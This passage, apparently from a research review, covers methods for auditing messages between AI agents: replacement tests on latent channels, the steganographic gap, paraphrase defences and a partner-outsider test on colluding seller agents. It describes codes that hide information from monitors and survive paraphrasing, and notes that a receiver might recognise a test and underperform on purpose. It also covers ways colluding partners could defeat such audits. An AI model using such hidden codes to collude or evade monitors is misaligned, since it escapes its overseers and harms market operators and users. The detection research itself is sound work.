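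Failing to find a content effect does not show that the effect is small, so Cheng and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen margin in either direction. They set the margin at 2.8 points because LatentMAS's developers claim an average gain of 2.8% over agents that communicate in text. All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and task passed, but the two Nemo combinations did not pass after a correction for multiple tests.

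The margin is fairly generous. The gains in the LatentMAS paper on these tasks range from −1.6 to +2.3 points, so a content effect could fall within the margin and still account for the whole gain on one task. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the average gain doesn't come from problem-specific content, at least for tasks like these.

Some of the benefit of a message seems to come from getting the receiver to answer in a readable format. On MedQA, accuracy was 14.7 points higher with the right message than with zeros in its place. Of that difference, 3.7 points came from damage done by the blank positions, 10.6 from having some real message instead of none, and only 0.4 from having the right one. Without a message, the receiver gave unreadable answers, which counted as wrong, in 554 of 2,500 attempts, compared with 34 when it had the right message. Among readable answers, accuracy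 was higher without a message (82%) than with the right one (76%), but this comparison may be unfair because the unreadable answers may have been mostly to hard questions.

A similar effect might explain why messages about other problems helped on MATH-500. Zhang and Emu cut off the receiver after 2,048 tokens and scored unreadable answers as wrong, so anything that made the receiver finish sooner would have raised its score.

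*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that agents did about as well or better on mathematics and science with no transfer between them. They did better than a single agent at writing code, but replacing the trained matrix that adapts the hidden states with a random one of similar scale improved those results, so the trained matrix does not explain the benefit.

### When the receiver needs the message

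A content effect near zero may mean that the channel fails to carry the content or that the receiver doesn't need it. To tell these apart, Cheng and colleagues invented a task that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender sees a register of four entries made from random strings, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver sees only a question asking which of four names goes with a given word, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

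They used this task on LatentMAS and two other systems, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver each time. KVComm passes on the cache from only some of the model's layers, in this case 11 of 36. C2C uses a trained network to translate one model's cache for a different model. Accuracy, in percent, over three runs of 500 questions was:

| System | Right register | Another question's register | Irrelevant register | Zeros |
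|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100 | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| KVComm | 32 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| C2C | 23 | 23 | 21 | 6 |

LatentMAS can clearly deliver private facts, so its small content effects on ordinary benchmarks suggest that the receiver could do without such facts there. In a supporting experiment, the receiver's prompt also included the register as text. The receiver then answered every question correctly, whether the cache held the right register, an irrelevant one or one from another question. It could get the information from its prompt, just as the seller's partner could get it from the spreadsheet.

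The choice of replacement also changes which of the other two systems looks better. With the real message, C2C scored 17 points higher than with zeros, and KVComm scored 7 points higher. When the replacement was another question's register, the gain was practically zero for C2C and 9 points for KVComm. The comparison with zeros would therefore favour C2C, in which the researchers detected no transfer of private facts. However, they tested C2C with only one pair of models and don't claim that its published gains are false.

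### When a wrong message does harm

LatentMAS's receiver scored only 11% when given another question's register, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. It gave the other question's correct answer about 64% of the time, compared with about 22% when the register was irrelevant. The receiver was therefore still using its messages, and the swapped ones led to wrong answers.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev et al., 2026) found the same kind of harm in a more natural task. Diffusion language models start with a masked answer and fill it in over several passes. In these experiments, the sender compresses its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, and the receiver takes these as input while filling in its own answer.

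The natural task used QASC, a set of science questions with eight options. Each question depends on two facts, and Gazzaev and colleagues gave one fact to each agent, along with four distractors. Over 1,000 questions, the receiver scored 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from another question. The identity splits the overall effect as follows:

+8.2 = −25.8 + 34.0

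The content effect of 34.0 points (95% interval 30.7 to 37.2) is strong evidence that the receiver uses the content of its messages. Only 8.2 points of the effect (5.7 to 10.7) are the benefit of receiving the right messages instead of none. The remaining 25.8 points are the harm from following wrong messages.

The measured effect of a wrong message depends partly on how the tester picks it. For QASC, Gazzaev and colleagues picked messages from questions with a different correct option, so a receiver that follows one will always be wrong. If the tester instead picks at random among questions with four options, about a quarter of the wrong messages will point to the right option by luck, which makes the effect of content look smaller. Cheng and colleagues checked for such matches on GSM8K and found that only 7 of 500 replacement messages came from a problem with the same answer, so luck can't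 explain why wrong messages did so well there.

An irrelevant message is a more neutral baseline because it contains nothing to follow. On the register task, LatentMAS scores 89 points higher with the right message than with another question's register, but 76 points higher than with an irrelevant message. Even an irrelevant message can have side effects. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the registers as short paragraphs and found that accuracy was about 5% or 6% whether they replaced the right paragraph with another question's paragraph, an irrelevant paragraph, or zeros. With another question's paragraph, 98% of the answers were readable but most were wrong. With irrelevant paragraphs or zeros, fewer than 30% were readable, and those were right about as often as guesses. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, so testers should also look at what the receiver wrote.

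### Targeted swaps

In a targeted swap, the tester changes one fact in the message and predicts the specific new answer the receiver should give. Getting that answer is more convincing than seeing accuracy fall, because a confused receiver has no reason to favour the answer that matches the new fact. The tester can edit a text message directly, for example by changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday". When messages are vectors that nobody can read, the tester has to change what the sender sees and deliver the resulting message, which may differ in other ways too.

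Gazzaev and colleagues did this with a small model, Tiny-A2D. Each problem was a chain of two to four lookup facts, split between the two agents. They built 1,000 pairs of problems in which the receiver had the same information but one of the sender's facts differed, which changed the correct answer. Accuracy was 8.6% with no message, 72.9% with the right message and 9.3% with a message from a problem with a different answer. The content effect was 63.6 points (95% interval 61.5 to 65.8). Unlike on QASC, a wrong message did not reduce accuracy, because the receiver could rarely answer correctly without help.

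Swapping the sender's fact changed the receiver's answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% the receiver gave the answer that matched the substituted fact. The second figure equals the accuracy with the right message, probably because a receiver given the message from the other problem in its pair is in exactly the same position as a receiver solving that problem. The swap therefore adds less independent evidence than it seems to, but it does show that the answer follows the sender's fact when everything else stays fixed.

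A larger model, Dream-7B, followed the swapped fact in every case on a task that required a question and a reply. Only the first agent knew which of ten slots it needed, and only the second had the table of codes. The first agent gave the right code in 100% of cases with the right messages, 9.8% with no messages and 0% with messages from another example.

The effect of messages also depended on their timing. When the agents could exchange messages only once, just before the decision, accuracy on the slot task was 10.8%, because the agent with the table found out too late which code to look up. On QASC, accuracy was 87.8% with a single late exchange and 80.8% with four exchanges. The right messages therefore raised QASC accuracy over silence by 15.2 points with the single exchange but by only 8.2 with four, so testers should keep the schedule that the agents normally use.

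Zhang and Emu suggest a way to find which part of a vector message matters. The tester starts with another problem's message, restores selected parts of the right one, such as certain layers, and calculates

(restored − other) / (right − other)

where each term measures how strongly the receiver favours the correct answer. A value near 1 means that the restored parts account for nearly all of the content's effect. They also recommend checking the software by using the real message as its own replacement, which should produce no effect at all.

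### Resampling the sender

When a replacement message comes from another case, everything the sender knew is different too. Resampling instead has the sender produce a new message from the same knowledge, so the replacement is both typical of the sender and appropriate to the case. Lowe and colleagues' measure of causal influence uses resampling.

Resampling is good at detecting arbitrary choices. Suppose two agents have to meet at one of two equally convenient stations, and the sender picks one at random and names it. A resampled message will name the other station half the time, and the receiver will go there instead. The message coordinates the agents even though it reports no fact about the world.

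For the same reason, resampling misses facts that the sender always reports, such as the coin in worlds 2 and 3. A change of treatment after a resample suggests that the treatment agent reacts to wording, or that the lab agent's advice varies from one note to the next. Resampling is useless with LatentMAS because the sender's part of the process involves no random sampling, and a second attempt produces the same cache.

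### Channels that somebody else designed

Training can create the sensitivity that a replacement test measures. Gazzaev and colleagues trained the Tiny-A2D channel partly by comparing right messages with wrong ones. Du, Wang and colleagues introduced Interlat in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. According to Cheng and colleagues, Interlat's receiver also learns to distinguish matched from mismatched messages. Nobody trained LatentMAS's receiver to make this distinction, so its responses to wrong registers are better evidence of how a language model treats an unfamiliar channel.

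Supervision also determined what the diffusion models' messages contained. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained small networks to write and read the vectors. For Dream-7B, they first trained the writing network to preserve the requested slot, the code or the correct QASC option, and then trained the receiver's side to use the result. The QASC messages may therefore convey "the answer is C" more than the sender's scientific fact, which would help explain why wrong messages did so much damage.

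The experiments show that facts can pass through such a channel and change the receiver's decision, but they provide no evidence about the sender's purpose, because the researchers chose what the messages would convey. The sender in LatentMAS doesn't choose what to send either, since the software automatically copies the sender's whole cache.

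## Messages that only the intended partner can read

A couple with no cat has agreed that "Did you remember to feed the cat?" means "I want to go home". When the woman asks her husband this at a dinner party, the other guests hear the same words but learn only that the couple seems to have a pet. Studying the sentence would not reveal the code, because many people ask the same question literally.

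The replacement tests described so far change the message but keep the receiver the same. *Counterfactual decoding* instead examines what a reader with different knowledge would recover from the unchanged message. The host would have fetched the couple's coats if he had known about their agreement, so the couple has a private code.

### Containing, extracting and acting on information

A particular reader may be unable to extract the information in a message, or may extract it without acting on it. For example, a husband may understand his wife's signal that she wants to leave a dinner but stay anyway.

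Mutual information measures what a message contains, regardless of who is reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. These have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader gets almost nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define *usable information* relative to V, the set of prediction methods available to the reader:

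I_V(M → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | M)

H_V(X) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any method in V can achieve when predicting X without the message, and H_V(X | M) is the lowest with the message. If X is the result of a fair coin toss, the lowest loss without the message is 1 bit. A reader who deciphers the message correctly 90% of the time, and assigns 90% probability to its answer, has an average loss of 0.47 bits. The message therefore contains 0.53 bits of usable information for this reader and none for a reader who can only guess.

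If V includes every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. A weak predictor introduces error into an estimate of mutual information, but a tester measuring usable information wants the result to reflect the reader's weakness.

Processing a message can't increase its mutual information with anything, but it can increase its usable information, as decryption does. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), usable information depends on the reader's inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it tends to find) as well as its computing power, so two equally powerful models may get different information from the same message. Average usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues assume that a reader can always ignore the message. However, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value for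 a single message can be negative if the model would have predicted better without it.

A reader may also be unable to decode a message because they lack a key. In the version of world 3 with a secret random sequence, a reader without that sequence couldn't extract the coin's result from a message, however much computing power they had. An auditor with no key and limited computing power can't tell this case from ordinary encryption.

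### The steganographic gap

Steganography means hiding a message inside one that looks ordinary. The traditional way to detect it is to compare suspicious messages with innocent ones. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) object that nobody has a sample of language-model reasoning known to be innocent, and that the best hiding schemes produce text with exactly the same statistics as innocent text.

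They propose comparing how much the same message helps two readers. The receiver knows the code, if there is one. The outsider, which they call the Sentinel, has similar abilities but doesn't know the code. The auditor chooses a task with known answers and scores both readers with and without the message. The *steganographic gap* is

Δ = [U_rec(with) − U_rec(without)] − [U_out(with) − U_out(without)]

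where U is the best score that each reader can achieve. Dividing Δ by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap, which is 1 if only the receiver benefits and 0 if both benefit equally.

For example, the two readers might have to guess a secret bit:

| | Accuracy without message | Accuracy with message | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Outsider | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

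The gap is 30 points, and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75. The formula measures each reader's improvement over its own baseline. If the outsider had improved from 30% to 70%, it would have gained as much as the receiver, and the gap would be zero even though the outsider would still be 20 points less accurate.

#### Experiments with known codes

Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the measure on codes they created. In their main experiments, the same model is both sender and receiver, because it reads its own earlier reasoning. The experiments therefore show whether the measure responds to a code, but not how it performs on two separate agents.

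In one experiment, researchers trained small models to keep track of a series of coin flips without writing "heads" or "tails". One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another learned to use "East" and "West" as well. For the model with four codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92 when the outsider knew none of them and 0.29 when it knew two. For the model with two codewords, the gap was 0.70 when the outsider knew neither. Missing two codewords can therefore handicap an outsider a lot or only a little, so an auditor has to measure the gap and can't infer it from the size of the codebook.

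Another experiment used Rot13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The receiver read the original reasoning, while the outsider read a copy with some of the words enciphered, so the researchers changed the message as well as the reader. Rot13 doesn't change digits, so the researchers first wrote out the numbers in words. The normalised gap then rose smoothly from 0 when no words were enciphered to 1 when all of them were. When the digits were left in, the gap on mathematical questions never exceeded 0.15, apparently because the outsider could get the answer from the numbers and equations. Text that looks like gibberish to people may therefore still be usable by a model.

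The same texts produced a large gap when the auditor asked a different question. The researchers had added remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" to some of the texts, and readers had to identify which ones. Digits don't help with this, so the gap grew sharply as more words were enciphered.

A code that any competent reader can understand produces no gap between the intended partner and other readers. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a more positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, while penalising it for mentioning the nationality. The model and a copy without this training each predicted the loan decision from the trained model's summaries with 88% accuracy. The tone conveyed information that the model was not supposed to write, but it wasn't a private code.

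#### False alarms and blind spots

A positive gap shows that the receiver gets more out of the message than the outsider does, but not that anyone hid anything. In a simple example from Anwar and colleagues, the message is the result of a coin toss, 0 or 1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A receiver that answers 1 whenever the total is above one half will be right 69% of the time, while an outsider that always answers 1 will be right half the time. The 19-point gap comes from the outsider's incompetence, since the message contains no code. The researchers recommend repeating the test with outsiders of different abilities, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of a code.

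A gap of zero isn't conclusive either. Suppose the sender encrypts the exclusive-or of a secret and a fact the receiver will learn only after deployment. During the audit, the receiver can decrypt the message but gets only a random bit. Anwar and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and that for any finite list of audit tasks, a message can hide information that is irrelevant to all of them. They also note that a receiver might recognise the test and deliberately do badly.

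The gap also measures only what readers can extract when an auditor asks them to. A partner may be able to decode a message but never do so in its own work, so the tester has to observe its behaviour to find out whether it acts on a code.

### What a paraphrase removes

One way to test whether a message contains a hidden code is to reword it and see whether the partner behaves differently. The rewording should keep the meaning and destroy the code, but it is hard to do both reliably.

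Anthropic has used paraphrases to look for hidden reasoning. As Anwar and colleagues describe the method, Anthropic fine-tunes one copy of a model on another model's reasoning and a second copy on paraphrases of that reasoning. If the second copy performs worse, the original text may have contained a code. Anwar and colleagues object that either result is ambiguous. If the copies perform equally well, the code may have survived the paraphrase, and if the second performs worse, the paraphraser may have lost some legitimate content.

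They tested this objection with six codes. They taught a model to convey an applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, in a loan summary, and to make the loan decision from such a summary. In this artificial data set, the right decision depended on nationality, and a reader who missed the code could reach only about 70% accuracy from the applicant's finances. The light paraphraser had instructions to keep all details, and the heavy one also had instructions to disrupt every possible code. The receiver's accuracy, in percent, was:

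| What conveyed the nationality | Original | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100 | 96 | 74 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Active or passive sentences | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Invented risk categories | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

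The light paraphraser completely removed only one of the codes. The heavy paraphraser disrupted all four that depended on formatting or wording, but had little or no effect on the last two, which depended on what the summary claimed. Even a perfect paraphraser would preserve those two, because it would keep the summary's claims the same.

The 38% figure for "employment" and "job" is worse than guessing. The paraphraser may have tended to replace each word with the other. If so, much of the code would remain, with the two words' meanings swapped.

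The heavy paraphraser also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the light one. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. When a receiver does worse after such a paraphrase, the tester can't be sure it was relying on a code.

Comparing readers worked better than paraphrasing here. On the original summaries, the receiver was 27 to 52 points more accurate than an outsider trained on ordinary summaries, including on the two codes that survived paraphrasing. Some of this gap came from unfamiliar style rather than secrecy. With the code in the headings, the outsider's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding.

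Anwar and colleagues planted all six codes through training. They acknowledge that codes models develop by themselves may be messier and easier to remove.

### The partner-outsider test

Denamganaï paraphrases a message and compares how the intended partner and an outsider react to the change. If the wording carries a code, the paraphrase should change the partner's behavior but not that of an outsider that doesn't know the code. He calls the difference between their reactions *Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, or PoPLi.

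The paraphrase comparison comes from his earlier preprint, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The idea is that a listener who cares only about meaning should treat all paraphrases of a message alike. He also compares the new test to cross-play, a method from research on cooperative games. Agents that trained together often do badly with unfamiliar partners, and the size of the drop in performance shows how private their conventions are.

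The test uses logs of finished runs and has five steps:

1. Take the prompt that the partner received at some point in the run, including the sender's message.
2. Make a second version in which a paraphrase replaces the message.
3. Sample several of the partner's replies to each version, and measure how far its actions differ.
4. Do the same with an outsider, which is a fresh copy of the partner's model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions, private channel or notes.
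5. Subtract the outsider's result from the partner's, and average over many points in the logs.

The formula is

PoPLi = average of TV(partner's actions after z, partner's actions after Π(z)) − average of TV(outsider's actions after z, outsider's actions after Π(z))

where z is the original message, Π(z) is its paraphrase, and TV is the total variation distance, with each reader's noise floor subtracted.

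Withholding the partner's notes from the outsider is essential. In the experiments below, the notes mentioned the code at every sampled point where a code existed, so an outsider with the notes could have followed it too.

The test uses the partner's own decisions as evidence, so unlike the steganographic gap, it doesn't require the auditor to choose a task or guess what might be hidden in the message.

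### The simulated market

Denamganaï tried the test in a market with three sellers and three buyers, all copies of DeepSeek v4-flash. The goods are worth 80 to each seller and 100 to each buyer, so the price determines how a seller and a buyer divide the difference of 20. Trading lasts ten hours. Once an hour, each seller can send the other sellers a message, which they read at the start of the next hour.

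One seller is the sender and another is its partner. In the code condition, both read in their private instructions that their bonus depends on their combined profit. They also read that the partner should hold its asking price if the sender's message starts with S and lower it if the message starts with L. The messages come from a script, not from the sender's model. The script has eight short remarks about the market, each with an S version and an L version that mean the same thing. The letters follow a random schedule, so a remark's meaning doesn't indicate which letter it will start with.

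There were five conditions, with ten markets each:

- In the *no collusion* condition, the pair had no agreement.
- With a *joint reward*, the pair shared a bonus, but the sender made only neutral remarks.
- With a *stated intention*, the pair shared a bonus, and the sender announced what it would do in plain words, such as "Sticking with my ask this hour".
- With a *code*, the pair shared a bonus and used the first letter.
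- With a *code and stated intention*, the sender did both. The words agreed with the letter in some hours and contradicted it in others.

In each condition, Denamganaï sampled 40 hours. For each reader, he drew five replies to the original message, five more to estimate the noise floor, and five to the paraphrase. He recorded whether the reader lowered, held, raised or withdrew its asking price. He also had a separate model, Claude Haiku 5.5, read all the sellers' messages and judge whether there was collusion. For the condition with both a code and a stated intention, he calculated the gap separately for the two kinds of hours:

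| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 10 of 10 |
| Stated intention | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 10 of 10 |
| Code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, in agreement | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 9 of 10 for both kinds of hours |
| Code and stated intention, in conflict | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | (same markets) |

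The gap clearly separates the markets with a code from those without one. It would probably stay below 1 even if the partner obeyed every coded letter, because the partner will sometimes do the same thing after a paraphrase without one.

The figure of 0.590 comes from a second run. In the first, the gap was 0.615, all of it due to the partner, since the outsider's reaction to the paraphrases was 0.000. Denamganaï repeated the test because the outsider hadn't known the partner's previous asking price, which could have made it behave differently for reasons unrelated to the code. In the second run, the outsider was given that price, and the gap hardly changed.

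#### Controls

The test would be misleading if the paraphrases changed the meaning or left the code intact. A language model judged that the meaning was the same in all 80 paraphrases from the earlier markets and in 151 of 160 from the later ones. The first letter changed in 76 of the 80 and in all of the 160. However, the judge is not very reliable. In a trial, it correctly identified only 81% of pairs of remarks known to have the same meaning. The same model had also written the paraphrases, so it may have missed errors in them.

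A further control checked that the partner followed the code, which it did in 35 of 36 hours during calibration. When the sender also stated an intention, the partner followed the letter less often, in 34 of 46 hours when the stated intention agreed with the letter and in 25 of 44 when it didn't. The stated intention therefore probably had some influence too.

An outsider might also fail to react because it almost always raises its price, whatever the message. In the code condition, it did so in 89% of its replies to the original messages. Denamganaï therefore also classified each reply by comparing it with the reader's own typical price. The gap was then 0.635 with the code alone, and between −0.050 and 0.053 in the three conditions without a code, so the outsider's tendency to raise its price doesn't explain the result.

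Finally, an outsider that ignored all messages would make the test look more specific than it is. In the stated-intention markets, Denamganaï compared the outsider's replies to the real message with its average replies to other messages the sender might have sent. The distance was 0.052 (0.003 to 0.104), so the outsider did respond to the messages, but only slightly. In markets without collusion, the interval included zero. That isn't surprising, since the neutral remarks gave a seller nothing to act on, but it makes those markets a fairly easy test. A harder test would use messages that give a partner innocent reasons to react to their wording.

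#### The monitors

Neither monitor that read only messages could tell the conditions apart. The one in the table flagged more markets without collusion than with the code alone, and it never identified the right pair of sellers. The second, which read only the sender's messages, answered "no" in all 50 markets.

The script produced the same distribution of messages in the code condition and the joint reward condition, so the second version, like any reader of the messages alone, could only guess which condition it was seeing. Its failure to tell them apart illustrates the problem but doesn't show that the monitor is bad.

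It is also debatable whether the other monitor's alarms in the no-collusion markets were false. Denamganaï reports that the sellers whose messages were not scripted talked openly about price floors. He had not instructed anyone to collude, but many auditors would want to know that competitors were discussing minimum prices. The alarms about these conversations may have been correct, even though the monitor could not detect the hidden code.

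### Limits of the partner-outsider test

The test can't detect a code that depends on what a message means. If two sellers agree that a remark about the weather means "hold" and a remark about football means "lower", a good paraphrase will keep the topic, so the partner will respond the same way. Denamganaï proves that, with a perfect paraphraser, the gap is zero whenever both readers respond only to meaning. Anwar and colleagues' loan summaries show that language models can learn such codes.

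A tester could look for messages that only the intended partner can read by swapping in a message with a different meaning and comparing how the partner and an outsider react. But partners may also respond differently from outsiders to plain language, for instance because they trust each other more. In a market, that alone could produce a gap between the two reactions.

An outsider with the same weights may already share the convention. If all copies of a model tend to read a certain phrase as an invitation to raise prices, the outsider will react along with the partner, and the gap will shrink. Anwar and colleagues may have seen this effect when they trained a version of GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher. Outsiders based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than outsiders based on GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may partly understand each other's ciphers, but that the newer models'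 stricter guardrails could also explain the difference.

Denamganaï suggests testing a series of outsiders to find out where a convention comes from. If the gap disappears when the outsider gets a summary of the pair's past exchanges, the convention came from their shared history. If the gap grows when the outsider is a different developer's model, the convention came partly from the weights. If the gap stays the same in both cases, the pair probably has a private channel. He hasn't yet run these comparisons. A different model may also be more or less sensitive to wording in general, which would change the gap by itself.

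The evidence so far comes from one model in one kind of market. The partner had instructions to use the code, which paraphrasing easily destroys. The results show that the test can detect a partner following a code, but they don't show why a sender would use one, because the sender followed a script. The test also changes only the latest message, so it would miss a convention that depends on earlier ones. Partners that expected a test could defeat it by agreeing on a way to recognise genuine messages and ignoring the rest.

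### Two colleagues with a shorthand

Many private conventions are harmless. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) treats understanding as dependent on the partner. A listener considers what this speaker is likely to mean and how closely the speaker's words usually follow standard forms. Two agents that work together long enough may therefore come to understand each other in ways a newcomer wouldn't. Denamganaï mentions harmless shorthand as a subject for future work, so this section uses a made-up example.

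Two agents handle refunds for an online shop, and half of the refunds need a manager's approval. The first agent has developed a habit of writing "Heads up, order 114 is in" when a refund needs approval and "FYI, order 114 is in" when it doesn't. Its colleague has recorded this in its notes. The colleague forwards the order to a manager 95% of the time after "Heads up" and 5% of the time after "FYI". An outsider who doesn't know the habit forwards 30% of orders after either message, the same share the colleague would forward without the message.

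The colleague handles 95% of orders correctly with the messages and 50% without them, while the outsider gets 50% right in both cases. The steganographic gap is therefore 45 points, and the normalised gap is 1, the same as for a perfect secret code.

The partner-outsider test gives a similar result. A paraphraser that doesn't know the shorthand might turn both openings into "Please note that order 114 has arrived". The colleague then forwards 30% of orders, as the outsider does. The colleague's behaviour changes by 0.65 after "Heads up" and by 0.25 after "FYI", an average of 0.45. The outsider's behaviour doesn't change, so PoPLi is 0.45, only a little below the values for the colluding sellers.

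A paraphraser that knows the shorthand would instead write "Order 114 needs a manager's approval" or "Order 114 doesn't need approval". The colleague does what it did before, but the outsider now understands the message. If the outsider follows it as reliably as the colleague does, its behaviour changes by 0.45 on average and PoPLi becomes −0.45. The result therefore depends on whose understanding of the message the paraphraser preserves. A large positive gap means that the paraphraser and the outsider both lack something the partner knows, which may be a secret or just a habit.

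Giving the outsider the pair's past exchanges, or the colleague's notes, would probably close the gap in this example. That wouldn't prove the shorthand was innocent, because agents can also use their shared history to pass on things they shouldn't. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that receivers followed messages swapped in from other cases, and that their performance fell to near chance without their shared history.

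It is more useful to translate the messages into plain words and ask whether the operator would object to them. A shop wants its agents to tell each other "This refund needs a manager's approval," but a market's operator does not want one competitor to tell another "Keep your price up this hour." The auditor must know the code to translate the messages. Neither the steganographic gap nor the partner-outsider test provides it, but both can indicate which messages are worth decoding.

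## What makes a signal deliberate

An auditor can decode a message and confirm that the partner follows it without knowing whether the sender wrote it to have that effect. This is partly because people mean different things by purpose. Biologists look for it in the history of a behaviour. Decision theorists consider what the agent would have done if it could have had the result without acting. The philosopher Paul Grice added a condition about what the sender wants its audience to notice.

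### Signals by function

Scott-Phillips defines a signal as an act that evolved for its role in an exchange and that triggers a response which also evolved for its role there. Smit explains that this slightly modifies a definition by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. With a cue, only the response evolved for that role, and with coercion, such as a push, only the act did. Neither animal has to understand anything, because the purpose comes from the history of the behaviour.

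The same idea applies to agents that learn. In a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis devised, the sender sees the state of the world but can only send signals. The receiver sees only the signals, but its action determines both agents' payoffs. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Lewis assumed that both agents choose their rules rationally and know each other's situation. Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple kinds of learning, so that the consequences of earlier behaviour reshape the rules for later behaviour.

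Two simple agents can learn to signal by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for heads and one for tails, each holding a ball marked 0 and a ball marked 1. It looks at a private coin, draws a ball from the matching urn, sends the number and puts the ball back. The receiver has an urn for each message and draws its action in the same way. Whenever the action matches the coin, each agent adds another ball like the one it drew. Over many rounds they will usually settle on a code, such as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The log will then look as if two of Lewis's rational players had worked out the code, even though neither agent has any expectations about the other.

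The urn sender is signalling by the functional standard, and so were the agents that Jaques and colleagues rewarded for influencing others. A frozen network from the referential game also meets the standard, even if it can no longer adapt.

*Exit Ghost?* describes a harder case, in which a bullfighter waits until he can see the bull, then waves his red cape so that the bull will charge. He acts voluntarily and for the effect, but nothing in the bull's brain evolved to respond to capes, so by Maynard Smith and Harper's functional definition this is manipulation, not communication. An agent that finds a string of characters that makes another model malfunction is doing much the same thing. An auditor would want to know about it, so the definition is too narrow for auditing, as well as too broad when applied to frozen networks.

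### Signals by choice

Formal definitions of intention start from the idea that an agent intended an outcome if it would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been certain anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. Bob would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew that the fire would destroy it.

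Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention for agents that maximise expected utility. EU(a) is the average value of action a's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each of them is. EU(a′, Oₐ) is the expected utility of an alternative action a′ if the outcomes in the set O still took the values that a would have given them. An agent that did a intended to affect O if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

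EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ₐ) for at least one alternative a′

EU(a) > EU(a′, O*ₐ) for every alternative a′ and every smaller set O* within O′

The first condition means that once the agent is sure of the outcomes in O′, some other action is at least as good as action a. The second requires that fixing any fewer outcomes would leave action a as the best choice, which keeps side effects out of O′.

In world 3, where the sender picks its message for its effect, suppose the sender earns 1 point if the receiver's action matches the coin. The coin shows heads, and the sender expects the receiver to obey, so sending 1 would earn 1 point and sending 0 would earn nothing. If the receiver were going to choose action 1 anyway, sending 0 would also earn 1 point, so the first condition holds. When the receiver's action isn't fixed, sending 0 is worse, so the second condition holds too, and the sender therefore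 intends to affect the receiver's action.

The leaking sender of world 2 gains nothing from the receiver's action. Its two messages are equally good for it before the tester fixes anything, so the second condition fails and the sender intends no outcome. It may not even be choosing its message. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't count an act as intended if the agent had no alternative, as in an epileptic seizure, and a poker player's shaking hands are similar.

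A third kind of sender could produce the same messages. It earns its point for describing the coin correctly, whatever the receiver does, so it chooses its messages for their accuracy. It would still prefer a true message if it were sure what the receiver would do, so it doesn't intend to affect the receiver. Developers train language models to be honest, which makes a preference for accuracy a realistic alternative explanation for an informative message.

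#### More than one reason

The larger set O′ is needed for agents with several motives. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he would gain from either death. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. He would give up the plan only if both deaths were certain, so checking one death at a time would wrongly suggest that he intended neither.

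A signal that serves two purposes could mislead an auditor. A seller might send its partner a coded remark both to keep today's price up and to preserve the partnership. If the auditor guarantees only today's price, the seller still sends the remark for the sake of the partnership, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the price was not a reason for sending it.

The result also depends on which alternatives the tester considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who picks a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend over one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. Similarly, if the seller's coded remark is also a polite greeting, being polite is part of its purpose when the tester compares it with silence, but sending the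 code is the only purpose when the tester compares it with another polite greeting.

#### Intending a particular result

An agent can intend to affect a variable without wanting the value it ends up with. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient survives, but does not intend the patient's death if it happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended result must be the best one the agent could have hoped for.

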